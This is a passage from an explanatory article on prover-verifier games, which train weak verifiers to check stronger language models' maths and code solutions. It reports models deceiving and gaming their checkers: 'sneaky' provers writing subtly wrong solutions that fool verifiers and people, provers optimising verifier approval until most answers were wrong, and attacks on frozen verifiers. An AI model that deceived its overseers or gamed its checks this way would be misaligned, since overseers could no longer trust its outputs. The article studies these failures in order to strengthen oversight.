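- *Soundness*: if the right answer is no, no prover can convince the verifier that it is yes.

A verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything, but neither approach gives it both properties. A verifier with both can have an acceptance gap of 100 points. But soundness requires more than a low acceptance rate for wrong answers in a test, because it covers every message that any prover could write.

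In one experiment, each image was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the question was whether the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the grid, so the prover sent it a position to check. The prover learned to send the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch most similar to a blue plus, and the verifier checked there and answered no.

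Anil and colleagues warn that a verifier's accuracy during training can be misleading, because the verifier may have learned to recognise some feature of the prover's messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. They therefore froze the verifier after training and attacked it, both by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly.

The verifier from the game still recognised every blue plus and rejected at least 99 percent of the other images. Under attack, a verifier trained with a prover whose goal was always the right answer accepted every image, so its rejection rate was zero. (The paper calls this rate both precision and specificity. It must be specificity, because precision can't be zero when a verifier recognises every true case.) A verifier trained without a dishonest prover may therefore have no defence against one, although these were very small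 networks on a simple task.

### Why it matters who commits first

The outcome of the game also depends on which player commits to a strategy first, because that player must allow for the other's best response. Game theorists call the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium*.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| The prover commits first | The prover does best by sending uninformative messages. |
| Both commit at once | A complete and sound verifier is an equilibrium, but so is one that ignores every message. |
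| The verifier commits first, before seeing the question | Every equilibrium has a complete and sound verifier. |
| The verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy | It can adopt the strategy "always give this answer", so it need not learn to check anything. |

A prover that commits first would hide the truth because informative messages raise its loss, which is −log of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose the right answer is yes for half of the questions. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 50 percent each time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages are informative, the verifier might give "yes" 90 percent when it is the right answer and 10 percent when it isn't, and the prover's average loss rises to 1.20. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading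 so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true.

If the verifier instead commits to accepting only proofs it can check, the prover's best response is to supply a proof whenever one exists. When the right answer is no, the prover has no valid proof to send.

Training a producer against a fixed consumer also has this order, because the consumer's behaviour is set before the producer's training begins. But nobody chose that behaviour to withstand the producer's best response, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

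### The theorem for written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game to maths problems, where the prover must find the answer as well as argue for it. The prover should write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in the *helpful* role and incorrect ones in the *sneaky* role. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the label.

Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1, and let q be 1 if the solution suits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem requires a reward r(v, q) that meets two conditions:

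r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

So any solution that suits the role earns more than any that doesn't, and among the solutions that suit it, more convincing ones earn more. Completeness now means the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and always gets a score of 1. Soundness means every incorrect solution gets a score of 0. By the theorem, a verifier and a helpful prover have these properties if and only if they are part of an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first.

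Part of the proof is that the players are not in equilibrium if either prover could earn more by switching solutions. If some incorrect solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover could switch to it. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could switch to a correct solution.

This argument assumes that the prover could write any solution, but a real language model samples its text and can learn only some of the possible strategies. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero error, which a small model may be unable to do. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that even if an equilibrium exists, they have no guarantee of finding it efficiently.

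The theorem also doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. A verifier that solved the shirt problem itself and then checked whether the solution it was given ended in 50 would be complete and sound, even if everything before the 50 was gibberish. The game can encourage clear reasoning only if the verifier can't reach its verdict without the reasoning.

### How the training works

The prover and verifier were models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, with light training on mathematical writing. The problems were grade-school maths questions, including 100,000 synthetic ones, with half for training the verifier and half for the prover. Each round has four steps:

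1. The verifier starts again from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. In the first round, all the solutions come from the original prover.
2. The verifier's weights are now fixed.
3. The prover also starts again from its original weights. Reinforcement learning trains it in both roles, with a prompt that tells it which role to play.
4. The new prover's solutions replace some of the verifier's training data for the next round.

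In step 1, the verifier compares pairs of solutions. If it gives a correct solution a score of 2 and an incorrect one a score of 1, this counts as 73 percent confidence that the first is better, and training raises that figure. The data contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so the verifier can't do well by approving or rejecting everything.

In each prover phase, the prover therefore trains against a fixed verifier. In the early rounds, as the previous sections would suggest, this produced incorrect solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. But here the verifier then trained on those solutions, so the same trick worked less well in the next round.

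Because both models learn, they could in principle develop a private language. Starting each round from the original weights and using separate problems make this less likely.

### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. The *signed* reward, which they call signed relative convincingness, compares the verifier's score for a solution with the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem. If the solution scores above average, its reward is the difference when it suits the prover's role and the negative of the difference when it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. The *gated* reward, or correctness-gated convincingness, is the verifier's score if the solution suits the role and −2 otherwise. The third reward is the verifier's score alone, with no roles.

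The table applies the first two rewards to invented solutions for the shirt problem. The average score is 0.5. (In training, scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.)

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed, helpful | Signed, sneaky | Gated, helpful | Gated, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear working, answer 50 | 2 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +2 | −2 |
| Clear working, answer 48 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | +1 |
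| Muddled working, answer 50 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Muddled working, answer 48 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The gated reward follows the theorem by putting correctness first for the helpful prover. The signed reward departs from the theorem by giving that prover −1 for the muddled solution with the right answer, less than it gives for the clear solution with the wrong answer. The signed reward still worked better in practice.

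A likely reason is that the gated reward let the two roles develop different styles. The sneaky prover learned quickly to be wrong but only slowly to be convincing, so the verifier could tell the roles apart by style without learning to find mistakes. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Its guesses remained accurate throughout training with the gated reward. With the signed reward, they were almost perfect at the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. The gated reward also failed to make the verifier consistently harder to fool from round to round, though its settings may not have been ideal.

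### What happened to the solutions

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. The same could happen with any reward that depends only on correct answers, although in this experiment the prover gave the final answer itself and no other model had to read the solution.

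In the main human study, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without calculators or scratch paper. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and left out four people who did no better than chance. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each prover, so a prover could not raise people's accuracy just by being right more often. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is 50 percent plus half the acceptance gap, which is the acceptance rate for correct solutions minus the rate for incorrect ones.

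According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors with solutions from the prover trained only for correctness. Some of this difference may reflect the length of the solutions, since people had only 45 seconds to read them.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover was much better at maths. But it gained about half as much accuracy as the prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives the final accuracy as about 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the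 lost accuracy a *legibility tax*.

The size of the tax is uncertain. The researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. The helpful prover also had to work out the answer in the same text that explained it, so having to write clearly may have limited its reasoning.

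The human study has gaps too. In each round, it left out about a third of the problems because their sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. The incorrect solutions came from the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes, not from the sneaky prover, so the study doesn't show that deliberately deceiving people became harder.

### Subtler mistakes and stronger verifiers

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler during training. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9 but gave 5 times 9 as 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the second solution is correct, so a reader has to compare the solution with the question to find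 the mistake.

GPT-4's ratings of small parts of the solutions show the same trend. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst part of each incorrect solution still scored very low. The mistakes became fewer and more isolated, but GPT-4 could still detect them.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that played only the sneaky role, using all three rewards. These provers needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. Within 8,000 steps, they could fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power only if that verifier came from the initial round. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, two of the three rewards still produced successful attacks until the fourth round. These results show that the verifiers became harder to deceive, but not that they were sound, since a different or longer attack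 might succeed.

The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, so a developer who deployed the helpful prover would be deploying a model that had also practiced writing convincing mistakes. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) warn in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that this skill could extend to manipulating people.

### How weak should the verifier be?

The verifier's size, measured by the computing power used for its initial training, made a large difference.

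| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training was unstable, and the prover was weak and hard to understand. |
| From a thousandth to about a sixtieth | The helpful prover improved, and the verifier became harder to fool. |
| Equal | The prover was accurate but hard to understand, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. |

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier was unable to check solutions. They suggest that when the verifier was as large as the prover, the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. A verifier of that size may also have been able to solve the problems itself, so it had less need for clear reasoning. They can't rule out poor training settings as a cause at either extreme.

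If the pattern is real, developers can't just use the strongest available verifier, and the best verifier size may change as provers improve. A verifier that suits people may also be different, because people and small models find different things difficult.

### A reward for the verifier's approval alone

In another run, the prover had no roles, and its only reward was the verifier's score, whether or not its solution was correct. Each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent. The verifier then trained on correct and incorrect solutions from throughout the round, and a new prover began training against the updated verifier.

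The prover started out fairly accurate, and nobody instructed it to make mistakes. It still ended up writing mostly wrong solutions because they scored well with a fixed verifier.

Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds. Among verifiers up to a hundredth of the prover's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds to prevent the collapse for all 8,000 steps. However, they did not always get better at resisting provers trained with the other two rewards.

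People judged the solutions from this run no more accurately in later rounds than in earlier ones. So a verifier can become harder to fool without clearly helping human readers. But this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed. Its only 10 participants had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a real change in the solutions.

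In the same pilot, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. This suggests that what fools a small verifier also fools people, but fatigue could also explain the decline. The human data for the verifier as large as the prover also come from the pilot. The main finding, that people found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge, does not depend on the pilot.

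### Separating the solving from the explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* describes a 2026 version of this idea. A solver first trains only for correctness, and its weights are then fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it.

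In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The paper proves a theorem like that of Kirchner and colleagues, except that the translator only has to agree with the solver instead of always being right.

The solver and translator were Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. The table gives results on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

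| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so its accuracy had to be within 0.2 points of the solver's. Its 56.9 percent accuracy mainly reflects faithful copying. Whether its explanations became easier to check matters more. They generally became shorter and more structured, and in the second round the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier. But the study did not test the explanations with people.

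The ordinary game also did far worse here than in the original experiments, where the legibility tax was about 20 points. According to the paper, this may be largely because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. A fairer comparison would give both systems the same chance to reason.

Separating the two jobs creates another difficulty, because the translator must write a solution that reaches the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, as it was on 43 percent of the problems. In those cases, the training reward subtracts points for scores above the average of the translator's attempts, but it gives below-average scores a larger, flat penalty of 2. The translator therefore has little reason to make a wrong answer look clearly doubtful, and users would have to rely on the verifier to reject it. The explanation also need not describe how the solver reached its answer,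 so it could not replace a record of the solver's reasoning.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day let a learned verifier question the prover over several rounds. In theory, a verifier that can ask questions can check many more kinds of claim than one that only reads a finished proof.

They also identify a weakness in the original theorem of Anil and colleagues, which holds only if the players' strategies are restricted in certain ways. With fewer restrictions, for some problems an equilibrium need not give a valid proof system, and a valid proof system need not be an equilibrium. Their version restores the link by having the players optimise the worst case instead of the average. The worst case matters because a verifier that is right 99 percent of the time can still be easy to fool on the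 remaining 1 percent, and a dishonest prover could concentrate on those cases.

In an experiment on code, GPT-4o mini inserted subtle bugs into correct Python programs, with a median change of seven characters. GPT-4o then trained as the prover and GPT-4o mini as the verifier for eight rounds. Every version of the game produced better verdicts than a verifier trained alone. The question-and-answer game and a variant with two provers that couldn't communicate did best, improving accuracy by around 11 percent. The two-prover variant also left the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

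Part of this advantage seems to have come from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone was too reluctant to accept programs, because its training kept only the examples it had judged correctly. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels, its accuracy rose sharply, while the games' accuracy changed little. The training also optimised average rather than worst-case performance, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to these models.

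### A verifier with proven soundness

All these verifiers are neural networks, so nobody can be sure that a new kind of false message won't fool them. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an ordinary program written by people as the verifier, with a mathematical proof of its soundness. The guarantee covers every question and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power that knows exactly how the verifier works.

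Their example is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which for 12 and 18 is 6. A short proof shows that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 18 − 12. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A program can check these facts with simple arithmetic, and no wording could make it accept 3 or 9.

The table shows how a model with 6.7 million parameters did on numbers up to 10,000.

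| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same examples with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Amit and colleagues guarantee soundness for every input but measure the prover's success only on average. If the verifier accepts a share β of the model's answers, and accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s, then at least β − s of the model's answers are correct. With β = 0.967 and s = 0.01, at least 95.7 percent are correct. More usefully, a user can run the verifier on a single answer, which they can't tell is right from the model's average accuracy.

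Learning to prove answers lowered this model's accuracy by only 1.2 points, but the task is far simpler than a maths word problem, so this is weak evidence about the legibility tax in general.

The paper also describes reinforcement learning in which the prover earns a reward whenever the verifier accepts. Rewarding acceptance alone is safe with this fixed verifier, because acceptance almost guarantees a correct answer. Training on examples first can give the prover its initial successes.

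The drawback is that someone has to write a sound verifier for each task. This is possible for arithmetic and formal proofs, but not for most advice or everyday arguments. Even in the shirt problem, a program could check that 0.8 × 50 = 40, but would also need a reliable way to confirm that the equation matches the question.

### When the verifier is a person

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a procedure that allows for mistakes by the person following it. The person checks one detail of the model's argument at a time, accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as a check fails. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, the person can limit the overall risk of accepting one, whatever the model writes.

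If each check exposes a false claim at least half the time and the person makes no errors, a false claim passes five checks at most 1 time in 32, or about 3 percent. But if the model and the person together complete each check properly only 98 percent of the time, we can guarantee only about a 90 percent chance that a true claim passes all five. More checks improve soundness but reduce completeness, and a tired reviewer makes the trade-off worse.

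The guarantee depends on checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Checking a conference schedule against a randomly chosen requirement can meet this condition, but asking the model to explain itself does not.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult expert questions, with a language model in place of the person. They used the setup from *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one untrained model questions another to decide whether to report or withhold each answer. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. The simulations do not show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.
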